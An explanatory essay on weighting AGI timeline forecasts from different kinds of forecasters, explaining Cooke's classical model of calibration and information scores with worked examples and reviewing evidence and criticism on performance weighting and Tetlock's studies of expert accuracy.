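# How Much Weight AGI Timeline Forecasts from Experts in Neighboring Fields Deserve

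## Who forecasts AGI and how far apart they are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that matches or beats humans across most or all cognitive work. Machine-learning researchers, economists, professional forecasters, investors and the heads of AI companies all publish forecasts of when AGI will first arrive. Their dates differ by decades. Some expect it in 2027, while others put the middle of their range around 2050 and allow a real chance that it will not arrive this century.

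A reader with several of these forecasts must decide how much weight to give each one. A plain average weights every forecaster equally, which is itself a judgement about how much each one knows. Following a single forecaster gives the others no weight. Any other choice requires a weight for each forecaster and a reason for it.

### The forecasters and what they have seen

Machine-learning researchers build and study AI systems, so they know which methods have stalled and which still improve with more computing power. Researchers at frontier laboratories (companies that train the most capable models) can also work with unreleased models, which professors usually cannot. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from both groups in August and September 2025. The academics were more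 skeptical that AI would speed up its own development explosively. The laboratory staff may have seen better evidence, or people who already expected explosive growth may have gone to work at the laboratories. Twenty-five interviews are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

Adjacent experts are specialists in other fields that bear on AI, such as economics, neuroscience, mathematics and biology. Economists, for instance, study how quickly firms adopt a new technology and how it affects wages and output. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts' disagreement about AI's economic effects came mostly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about the pace of AI progress. This suggests that economists' special knowledge bears mainly on what happens once capable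 AI exists. It should count for more in forecasting when labor will be automated than in forecasting when AI will reach a given capability in the laboratory.

Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusual accuracy. Most earned the label by finishing in the top 2 percent in one year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, and the rest did very well on a public forecasting site. The questions were mostly geopolitical. Superforecasters are practiced at turning vague impressions into probabilities and revising them, but they have no inside knowledge of AI laboratories.

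Futurists work from long-run patterns in technology. Ramez Naam, a novelist and futurist, was early to foresee the fall in the cost of solar power and batteries. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues the skeptical side on AI that improves itself. It is unclear whether skill at forecasting solar costs carries over to AI, and the weight his view deserves depends largely on whether it does.

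Company leaders see the unreleased models, the budgets and the research plans. They also raise money and recruit staff on the promise of what they are building, and their decisions can affect when AGI arrives. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, the Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). Co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of what Legg calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, provisionally 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

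A few people forecast AI as their main work and don't fit well into any of these groups. The AI Futures Project, a small research organization, builds numerical models of AI progress and revises its dates every few months. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is its latest revision. Independent commentators such as Zvi Mowshowitz follow the same evidence and publish their own odds. His *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) came out a week after that update.

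### The current dates

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks several of these groups the same questions in monthly surveys (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Its 339 experts are highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer, for comparison. Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so people with access to the strongest unreleased models probably make up a small part of the panel.

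The table compares AGI dates from LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, with forecasts from later in the year. The LEAP dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The last row comes from the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report predicts "AGI 2027" without defining the term, so nobody can say in advance what would make the prediction wrong.

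| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April to May 2026 | A commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065 |
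| LEAP superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April to May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, absent a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028, absent a deliberate slowdown |
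| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Under 50% in 2027, but not far under |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 (provisional) |
| *State of AI Report 2026* (Lee) | October 2026 | "AGI", undefined | 2027 |

LEAP's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers only 80 percent likely. The panel's chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about half of 80 percent, or 40 percent. That chance reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s, assuming a straight line between the published points for 2050 and 2065. These figures are rough, because the median probability and the median date may come from different experts.

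Definitions explain part of the spread. Mowshowitz notes that "timelines" can mean the time until a capability exists, until it affects the physical world, or until humans can no longer change course. Wording matters even within one survey. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labor. A footnote in LEAP's publication gives a second, looser wording that sets the bar at top human performance instead of the 90th percentile.

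But the definitions cannot explain the largest gap in the table. Top-Expert-Dominating AI has the earlier date, even though it has to beat the best experts and LEAP's AGI only has to beat a very good professional. LEAP does add a ceiling on cost and counts AGI as having arrived only when most panelists agree that it has, and the AI Futures dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Those differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than twenty years. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that, across the field, people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often come to very different conclusions.

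The forecasts also differ in age. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the AI Futures Project with the shortest timelines, gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. By November all six contributors to the project's update thought it would likely arrive in 2027. The main cause of the change was a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. In their most aggressive forecast three months earlier, that had less than a 4 percent chance. LEAP's experts answered in the spring, before any of this, and some of them would presumably give earlier dates now.

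### Quantiles, calibration, informativeness and weights

A **quantile** is the value that a forecaster thinks the truth will fall below with a stated probability. LEAP's experts have a 25 percent quantile of 2039 for AGI, a 50 percent quantile (the median) of 2050 and a 75 percent quantile of 2065. Quantiles show how unsure a forecaster is, which a single date doesn't show. LEAP also asked what share of US work hours in 2030 people will do with the help of generative AI. The median expert's middle forecast was 18 percent and the 25 percent quantile was 9 percent, which means that expert saw a 75 percent chance that the share would be at least 9 percent.

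**Calibration** is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. If a forecaster gives 5 and 95 percent quantiles for twenty quantities, about nine in ten of the ranges, or eighteen, should contain the true value. If only eleven do, the forecaster is overconfident, and that person's narrow range for AGI deserves suspicion.

A well-calibrated forecaster can still give forecasts too broad to be of much use. **Informativeness** measures how narrow a forecaster's distribution is compared with a spread-out reference distribution. If the reference spreads the probability of AGI's arrival evenly over the hundred years from 2027 to 2126, a forecaster who spreads it evenly over ten of those years scores the natural logarithm of 100/10, or about 2.3. One who spreads it over eighty years scores the logarithm of 100/80, or about 0.2. Informativeness counts only alongside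 calibration, because the narrower forecast is also far more wrong if AGI arrives outside its ten years.

A **weight** is the share of influence a forecaster has on the combined answer. The AI Futures Project's range for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 has its midpoint at 50 percent. LEAP's experts give roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 (a quarter of 80 percent), so their chance for 2028 must be much lower. If we assume it is 3 percent and treat the two events as the same, equal weights give a combined forecast of 26.5 percent. Putting nine-tenths of the weight on LEAP gives about 8 percent, and putting nine-tenths on the AI Futures Project gives about 45 percent. With the same two forecasts, the choice of weights determines whether AGI before 2028 looks like a remote possibility or nearly a coin flip.

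### Why credentials do not settle the weights

Ranking forecasters by their standing in the field does not show which of them to believe when highly credentialed experts disagree. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock encountered this problem in the 1980s, when highly credentialed geopolitical analysts disagreed at the most basic level about how the Cold War was going and what would come next.

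AI forecasting has the same problem. On the questions in LEAP's first three waves that let forecasters express uncertainty, 51 percent of the total variation came from disagreement between experts, and the other 49 percent came from uncertainty within each expert's own forecast. The experts' fields explain little of the disagreement, since differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were small and rarely statistically significant. Giving extra weight to the computer scientists on this panel would therefore hardly change the combined forecast.

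The larger divide is between the panel and people outside it. Murphy and colleagues compared the panel's forecasts with those of the leaders of frontier laboratories, who were then predicting human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029. The average expert gave only a 23 percent chance to the fast scenario closest to some of those claims, and a 28 percent chance that progress would stall near its current level. Credentials do not settle this disagreement either, because the panel has more academic distinction but the leaders have access to their laboratories' work.

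Accuracy on questions that now have answers is a better basis for weighting forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters' predictions lagged furthest behind it, while company leaders' predictions ran slightly ahead. Nobody has a track record on AGI itself, so any score has to come from other questions.

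Forecasts can also be weighted by how relevant the forecaster's knowledge is, which depends on which step of the forecast is in doubt. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's report covers the automation of AI research but not what follows. People with long timelines often accept that AI will automate AI research but doubt the next step, because an AI that is better than its makers at machine learning may still have to collect data in other domains before it can outdo experts there. Staff at AI laboratories know most about the first step, but a biologist who knows how long an experiment takes may be better able to judge the second.

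The last basis is independence, the extent to which a forecaster's errors differ from everyone else's. The six forecasters in the AI Futures update all used the same METR report as their biggest single source of evidence, so averaging their forecasts as six separate votes would count one METR estimate six times. Hassabis and Legg work at the same company and presumably see much the same internal results. Agreement among people who share evidence is weaker support than agreement among independent forecasters, but it is still evidence. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) do not give much weight to company researchers' claims that automated AI research will come soon, since many other researchers have longer timelines. But they reason that if nobody at the companies thought it possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do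 is at least some evidence for it.

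## How test questions become weights, and whether the weights help

The best-known method for weighting experts by their accuracy on answerable questions is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and colleagues at Delft University of Technology developed from the late 1980s. Analysts have used it to estimate how radioactive material would spread after a reactor accident, how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea, and how dangerous the volcano on Montserrat was while it was erupting. As with the date of AGI, nobody could look up the answers and the experts disagreed.

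An analyst using the model asks each expert two sets of questions. The target questions are the ones the analyst wants answered. The seed questions come from the same field, and the analyst knows their answers or soon will, but the experts do not. Experts answer every question with 5, 50 and 95 percent quantiles. General-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, make poor seeds. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report that experts do no better on them than other people, and that scores on them do not predict performance in the expert's own field. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, say the best seeds are questions from the experts' field whose answers will come out shortly after the elicitation session. The method assumes that experts who judge uncertainty well on the seeds will also do so on the targets.

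### The calibration score

The three quantiles divide the possible answers into four bins: below the 5 percent quantile, from there to the median, from the median to the 95 percent quantile, and above that. If an expert's probabilities are right, the shares of true answers in these bins should be p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Once the answers are known, the analyst calculates the observed shares, s, by dividing the number of true answers in each bin by the number of seeds, N.

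Suppose three experts answer the same 20 seed questions. Perfect calibration would put 1, 9, 9 and 1 true answers in the four bins, and Expert A gets those counts. Expert B gets 2, 7, 9 and 2. Expert C gets 5, 5, 5 and 5, so half of the true answers fell outside C's 90 percent ranges.

The gap between the observed and the expected shares is their relative information:

I(s,p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

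The sum is zero when the two lists match and grows as they diverge. An empty bin adds nothing. For Expert B the sum is 0.10 ln(0.10/0.05) + 0.35 ln(0.35/0.45) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.45) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.051. For Expert A it is 0, and for Expert C it is 0.511.

Even a perfectly calibrated expert will seldom get a perfect match, because chance affects how many true values fall into each bin. The analyst therefore needs to know how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. If the expert's probabilities are right and the true values fall into the bins independently of one another, then when N is large, 2N·I(s,p) follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, since any three of the four shares determine the fourth. The calibration score is the probability that a random draw from this distribution is at least as large as the expert's value of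 2N·I(s,p).

Expert A's value is 0, and every draw is at least that large, so the score is 1. Expert B's value is 40 × 0.051, or about 2.03, and the score is 0.57, which means more than half of perfectly calibrated experts would do worse than B through bad luck. Expert C's value is 20.4, and the score is 0.00014. A perfectly calibrated expert would score as low as C about once in 7,000 tries.

The score falls very fast as misses accumulate. Colson and Cooke give a simplified case in which an expert states 90 percent ranges for ten quantities. The chance that a calibrated expert would miss three or more is 0.07, four or more 0.01, and five or more 0.002.

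Small differences between good scores mean little, however. A bin cannot hold 4.5 truths, so the best possible score with ten seeds is 0.83, and a score of 1 requires at least 20 seeds. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical ranges for ten seeds and differed only in four medians. The expert whose four medians exactly matched the truth forecast better but scored 0.39, while the other scored 0.83. A truth that equals the median counts in the bin below it, so the exact answers made the two middle bins more uneven. The chi-square curve is also a poor approximation with only ten seeds. Hanea and Nane conclude that any score above a threshold such as 0.05 may count as good, and that analysts should not rank experts by small differences above it.

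### The information score

The information score measures how informative an expert's distribution is relative to a flat one built from the panel's own answers. To build the flat distribution for each question, the analyst takes the lowest and highest values among all the experts' quantiles and the true answer, if known, extends that span by 10 percent at each end, and spreads probability evenly over the result. The expert's score on the question is the relative information of the two distributions. For each of the four bins, the analyst multiplies the expert's probability (0.05 or 0.45) by the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the share of the span that the bin covers, then adds the four results. The expert's overall score is the average over all seed questions.

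In Hanea and Nane's examples, where the answer lies between 0 and 100 percent, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 gets an information score of 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 gets 1.14. Halving the range added about 0.6, and halving it again would add about 0.6 more. The score therefore rises only logarithmically as the range narrows.

This score hardly depends on the true answers, so experts can raise it as far as they like by moving their quantiles closer together. It also depends on who else is on the panel, because one expert with extreme answers widens the span and makes everyone else look more informative.

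### From two scores to one weight

An expert's raw weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. Dividing each raw weight by the total makes the weights add up to 1. Suppose the three experts have information scores of 0.6, 1.2 and 2.0. On a scale from 0 to 100, those scores match 90 percent ranges about 38, 19 and 8 points wide, centered on 50. The table leaves out the cut-off for now.

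| Expert | Truths in the four bins | 2N·I | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| B | 2, 7, 9, 2 | 2.03 | 0.57 | 1.2 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20.4 | 0.00014 | 2.0 | 0.00028 | 0.0002 |

Expert C gets almost no weight despite giving the narrowest ranges. C's information score is about three times A's, but C's calibration score is about 7,000 times lower. Narrowing the ranges further could not make up the difference, because each halving adds only about 0.6 to the information score, and C would need roughly 7,000 halvings to match A's product of the two scores. In *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, Cooke (2016) treats this imbalance as intended. Information should separate experts who are about equally well calibrated, which is how B outweighs A.

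The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. Suppose A, B and C put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 10, 30 and 90 percent. Equal weights give 43 percent, and the weights in the table give 21 percent. If the analyst followed Hanea and Nane's advice and treated A and B as equally well calibrated, their weights would be one-third and two-thirds, and the forecast would be 23 percent. In this example, the doubtful part of the scoring, which is the comparison of A with B, changes the result by two or three points, while removing C changes it by more than twenty.

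The analyst tries each expert's calibration score as the cut-off, combines the forecasts of the experts who meet it, and scores that combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert. The model uses the cut-off that gives the highest product of calibration and information. In the example, the possible cut-offs keep all three experts, only A and B, or only A. If A alone scored best, the combined chance of AGI by 2035 would be 10 percent, so the choice of cut-off can matter more than the weights of the experts who remain.

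The cut-off is included because Cooke proves that, when it is above zero, experts maximize their expected weight over a long run of questions only by stating what they believe. He also considers the simpler approach of searching directly for the weights that make the combination score best on the seeds. On real data, those weights generally do not match how well the individual experts did, so an expert's influence would look haphazard and experts might try to game the system.

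In a common variant, analysts give each expert a separate weight for every question, multiplying the expert's calibration score by their information score on that question. An expert who is unsure about a question can give a wider range and so have less influence on it. For AGI, a forecaster with a narrow range of dates would outweigh an equally well-calibrated forecaster with a wide one. That makes sense only if the forecaster's calibration on the seed questions extends to dates decades away.

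### Performance weights against equal weights

Expert C is not unusual. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, collected 49 studies that had used the model since 2006, on subjects such as volcanoes, invasive fish, air traffic control and grants for child health insurance. Of the 516 experts, only 133 had calibration scores above 0.05. Within a study, the best expert's score was generally at least 10,000 times the worst expert's. Still, most studies had one or two experts with acceptable scores.

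Equal weighting handles overconfidence better than one might expect. When overconfident experts disagree, their narrow ranges cover different values, so the average of their distributions is wide enough to include most true values. But the combined range may be wider than it needs to be. Colson and Cooke describe a study of the damage that ship-borne invasive species do in the Great Lakes, in which nine experts answered 13 test questions and performance weighting gave weight to only two of them. The performance-weighted combination had a calibration score of 0.93, against 0.04 for the equally weighted one. The two combinations had similar medians for the damage, but the equally weighted ranges were on average 34 percent wider.

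Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights beat equal weights on the product of calibration and information in 32 of 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. This result is weak evidence by itself, because the same seed questions were used to set the weights and to judge them, and the analysts had picked the cut-off that maximized the score used to compare the methods.

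A fairer test needs questions that played no part in setting the weights. Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80 percent of the seeds in each study and scored both methods on the other 20 percent, averaging the results over every possible split (45 for a study with ten seeds). Performance weights scored better in 26 of the 33 studies. In the larger collection, Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights scored better in 42 of 49. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would come up about twice in ten million tries. The 49 studies are probably not fully independent, since six dealt with child health insurance and came from one research center, but leaving those six out could not overturn the result.

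However, performance weighting won by gaining much more in narrowness than it lost in calibration. On the questions held back for testing, the average calibration score was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the performance-weighted combinations were about twice as informative. Both calibration scores look good, but a test on two questions can hardly detect a badly calibrated combination, so narrowness decides more of these comparisons than it would with a longer test. A reader who mainly wants to avoid being surprised by the date of AGI might reasonably prefer the wider, equal-weighted forecast.

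### Whether experts really differ

Experts who scored well may also just have been lucky on the seeds. Under what Cooke and colleagues call the random-expert hypothesis, scores differ because of good days, bad days and the choice of questions, not because some experts are better than others. They tested it by scrambling the panels. With a panel of 15 experts and ten seeds, for example, a computer deals out the 15 answers to each seed at random among 15 artificial experts, so each artificial expert gets a mixture of real people's answers. If the hypothesis is true, the scrambled panels should score much like the real one.

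Scrambling makes a difference when some experts are consistently better than others. Suppose one person on a panel is well calibrated and the rest are badly overconfident. After scrambling, every artificial expert holds mostly overconfident answers, so nobody scores well and the panel's average score falls. Cooke and colleagues scrambled each of 49 panels 1,000 times. The real panel's average calibration score was above the median of the scrambled panels' scores in 42 studies, and in the top 5 percent in 20 studies, compared with the two or three expected by luck. If only luck separated the experts, the probability of such a pattern across all 49 panels would be about 3 in a trillion.

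The same calculation shows that the hypothesis may hold for some panels. If an analyst concluded that the experts differed in all 49 studies, about 11 of those conclusions would be wrong. The differences were also clearer in studies with more seed questions.

Rejecting the random-expert hypothesis does not require rejecting equal weights, although Cooke and colleagues argue that it does because weighting experts equally assumes the hypothesis. Analysts can believe that experts differ and still weight them equally if they think ten questions measure the differences too poorly to be worth using. The scrambling test shows that there are differences to measure, and the tests on held-back questions assess whether the measurements are good enough to improve a forecast.

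### How much closer to the truth

Calibration and information are scores for whole distributions, and they don't measure how close an expert's median is to the truth. Cooke and colleagues checked this separately, using a plain average of the experts' medians as the baseline. The median of the performance-weighted distribution was 58 percent closer to the truth than the baseline, a performance-weighted average of the medians was 43 percent closer, and the median of the equally weighted distribution was 29 percent closer.

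"58 percent closer" means that the baseline's typical error was 1.58 times as large, so the error shrank by about 37 percent. The corresponding reductions for the other two methods are 30 and 22 percent. Equally weighted distributions were 29 percent closer than the baseline, so some of the gain comes from averaging whole distributions instead of medians rather than from performance weights. The two kinds of averaging can give quite different results. If two skewed distributions have medians of 1 and 9, the medians average 5, but the combined distribution can have a median of 3. Compared with equally weighted distributions, the more serious rival, performance weights make the error about 18 percent smaller (a ratio of about 1.58/1.29, or 1.22).

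These results also come from the seeds that set the weights, so they probably overstate the benefit of performance weighting. Tests on held-back questions give it some support. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani split the seeds from an older collection of studies in every possible way and made 75 million predictions. Colson and Cooke report that the truth was closer to the performance-weighted median in 74 percent of them.

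### Clemen's objections

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), the decision analyst Robert Clemen questioned whether the weights give experts a reason to answer each question honestly, and whether the method works on questions other than those used to set the weights.

The calibration score can reward dishonest answers. An expert whose cautious ranges contain all 20 true values, ten on each side of the medians, would score 0.24, because a calibrated expert should miss about two. The expert could raise the score to 1 by deliberately giving absurd ranges for two of the questions, one far too high and one far too low.

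Cooke (2008) replied in *Response to discussants* that rewarding single answers and producing a well-calibrated, informative combination are quite different goals. In his example, two people forecast rain on 1,000 days, and each uses the probabilities 5, 15, and so on up to 95 percent equally often. For the first person, it rains on 5 percent of the days with a 5 percent forecast, 15 percent of the days with a 15 percent forecast, and so on. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50 percent and always rains when it is above. The standard scoring rule for single forecasts gives the second person the higher score, 0.835 to 0.665, even though that person's probabilities are very poorly calibrated.

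The example supports Clemen as much as Cooke. The badly calibrated forecaster told wet days from dry ones perfectly, and most people planning a picnic would rather listen to that one. Similarly, someone forecasting AI progress might reliably know which milestones will come early and which late, but state the probabilities badly. A calibration score would miss that valuable knowledge. An analyst with enough scored questions could correct the forecaster's probabilities instead of excluding the forecaster.

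To test performance weights on questions that weren't used to set them, Clemen removed one seed at a time, set the weights on the rest, and used them to predict the missing one. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, and at least that many wins would happen about one time in five if the methods were equally good. Cooke checked half of these results and agreed with the numbers but not the procedure, because when a study has few seeds, removing a question that an expert missed badly raises that expert's score on the others. The expert then gets extra weight on the very question they got wrong, and this repeats as each seed is removed.

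Cooke instead split the seed questions in each of 13 larger studies in half, set the weights on each half and tested them on the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of 20 or more wins would be about 0.005. Cooke reports 0.0012, which is the chance of 21 or more. The result is still strong, and it partly answers the concern about very short tests, since each test had at least eight questions.

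The margins are less reassuring. In one study both wins were tiny (0.0004135 against 0.0003638, and 0.0001559 against 0.0001539), and both methods were very poorly calibrated. In a study of radioactive material washed out by rain, the performance-weighted combination scored 0.0002 on one half, while the equally weighted one scored 0.073, over 300 times as much. Counting wins is a sensible way to compare two methods over many studies, but for a single question such as the date of AGI, it also matters how badly a method fails.

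Researchers outside Cooke's group have found mixed results. Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, also removed one seed at a time, in 40 of the early studies, and found no significant difference between the two ways of weighting. Cooke and Colson object that the procedure has the bias described above, and that Lin and Cheng did not report checking their code against the model's standard software. In an earlier paper by the same pair, many of the scores do not match the published ones. These complaints are fair, but they show only that the result is unreliable, not that the opposite is true.

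### Few questions, few experts

Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, criticized the other weak point, that ten questions can reveal little about a person. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, report Bolger and Rowe's figure of 1,546 judgments to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration between experts, which is more than any expert will sit through. Cooke (2015) replied in the same journal issue as Bolger and Rowe that they had not used the large public record of expert performance.

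Both sides are partly right. Suppose an analyst gives experts ten seed questions and distrusts anyone whose 90 percent ranges miss the true answer three or more times. A well-calibrated expert will fail this test 7 percent of the time. An expert whose ranges contain the true answer only half the time will pass about 5 percent of the time, but one whose ranges contain it 80 percent of the time will pass 68 percent of the time. Ten questions are therefore enough to identify grossly overconfident experts, but far too few to rank experts who are all reasonably good.

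About three-quarters of the experts in the 49 studies had calibration scores below 0.05, which suggests that gross overconfidence is the common problem. That explains how the weights can help despite so few seeds, because most of the benefit would come from dropping people like Expert C. But with fewer seeds, even Expert C would be harder to identify. If Expert C had answered only eight seeds, with two truths in each bin (the same shares as before), the calibration score would have been 0.043, which is about 300 times higher than with 20 seeds and close to the usual threshold. The original recommendation was eight to ten seeds, but Hanea and Nane now advise at least 15.

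Small samples also often concentrate the weight on very few people. In the 33 studies, the version with a separate weight for each question gave all the weight to a single expert 13 times, and the version with one weight per expert did so 15 times. Critics find it odd to assemble a panel and then listen to one member. Cooke and his colleagues have three answers, some stronger than others.

An expert with zero weight may still contribute to the combined forecast. Hanea and Nane give an example from a study of ice sheets, in which removing one zero-weight expert from the panel entirely lowered the combination's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3. This happened because everyone's answers, including those of zero-weight experts, set the range of possible values. That expert's opinion about which values were likely had no influence.

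Another answer is that a zero weight often means other experts have already supplied the same knowledge. That may be true when the experts agree, but it is less convincing for AGI, where the experts given zero weight could be the only ones who hold a particular view.

On held-back questions, Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights had a larger advantage over equal weights when one expert got all the weight (a typical score ratio of 2.0) than when several experts shared it (1.4). Some panels do have an outstanding expert, and giving weight to the others on those panels makes the combined forecast worse.

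It is hard to be sure who the outstanding expert is. A 2018 study of ice sheets and sea level had 20 experts and 16 test questions. Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights for each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts got some weight in at least one set. For seven of them, the weight ranged from 0 to 1, where 1 means the forecast relied on that expert alone, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that their tests support the method in general but not the particular weights that any one study produces. Anyone weighting AGI forecasters would be relying on just one set of weights for one target.

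### Other ways to use the same experts

Williams and colleagues compared equal weights, the classical model, and the Sheffield Elicitation Framework on one group of experts, who were helping to plan a clinical trial of a test for motor neuron disease. In the Sheffield method, experts first give their own distributions, then discuss them and agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe. All three methods did better than the individual experts, and the Sheffield method did best. The study covered one panel and one subject, so the ranking could easily differ elsewhere. But it suggests that discussion can provide some of the benefit of weighting, at least when the experts are willing to revise their judgments.

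Performance weights also seem to help less once someone has already picked the best people. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, by Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, uses data from the US intelligence tournament that produced the superforecasters. From the third year on, their team grouped the previous year's best participants together without telling them. This group did better than the others each time, though not by a statistically significant margin. When Hanea and colleagues applied the classical model's weights within the group in 2013–14, accuracy improved slightly, but again not significantly, even though they tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them. The weights have little to correct in a group with no Expert C, so they would probably help a panel of superforecasters less than a mixed panel of company leaders,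 professors and futurists.

Bolger and Rowe also asked for studies in which the true answers to the target questions later become known, but there are hardly any. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) presents the data from the 45 studies carried out by 2006, and Colson and Cooke write that the targets were later observed in only two of them. The next 33 studies had no such observations. Almost all of the evidence for performance weights therefore concerns how well performance on some seed questions predicts performance on others, when the same people answer both in the same session and the questions come from their own field.

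## How well experts, generalists and futurists forecast outside a field of their own

The studies behind performance weights tested experts on questions from their own fields. Economists and biologists who forecast AGI are working outside their fields, and machine-learning researchers are too, to some extent, because the date of AGI also depends on costs, investment and regulation. How much weight these forecasts deserve depends partly on how much accuracy people lose outside their specialty.

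### Tetlock's specialists and dilettantes

Philip Tetlock ran the largest test of how well experts forecast outside their own fields and published it in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over almost 20 years, he asked 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics about countries and subjects both inside and outside their specialties. Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* reports that the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience, and that they answered each question by dividing ten points among three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75 percent, between 1.75 and 3.25 percent, or above 3.25 percent. Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and for discrimination, which is the ability to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't.

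The experts barely beat a rule that gave every outcome a one-in-three chance. They were no more accurate in their own fields than outside them, and long experience didn't improve their accuracy. Simple rules that extended the recent past beat them, and more sophisticated statistical models beat them by a wide margin.

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) found that the people Tetlock called "dilettantes" also had PhDs and were forecasting outside their precise area. The only real amateurs were Berkeley undergraduates, who did far worse than the experts. Tetlock's result is therefore about experts in adjacent fields, though readers often take it to mean that a well-informed amateur forecasts as well as a specialist. A scholar of Latin America loses little accuracy when answering questions about the Middle East, which is some reason not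 to dismiss an economist's AGI date merely because it comes from an economist.

Tetlock drew a broader lesson from the forecasts of dilettantes, his term for experts predicting outside their specialty. Menand's *Everybody's an Expert* quotes him on "diminishing marginal predictive returns for knowledge" and on his view that leading academics read new situations no better than journalists or attentive newspaper readers. The dilettantes' forecasts are good evidence for diminishing returns but weaker evidence about newspaper readers, since someone with a doctorate in a nearby subject is an unusually well-prepared reader.

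The economist Bryan Caplan objects that Tetlock was too hard on the experts, because he asked difficult questions and offered only plausible answers. Experts therefore got no credit for knowing that most imaginable outcomes, such as growth of a million percent, won't happen. The objection is sound, but it doesn't help much with AGI, because forecasters already agree that AGI won't arrive next week. They disagree about 2028, 2040 and 2060, which are all answers an informed person could give.

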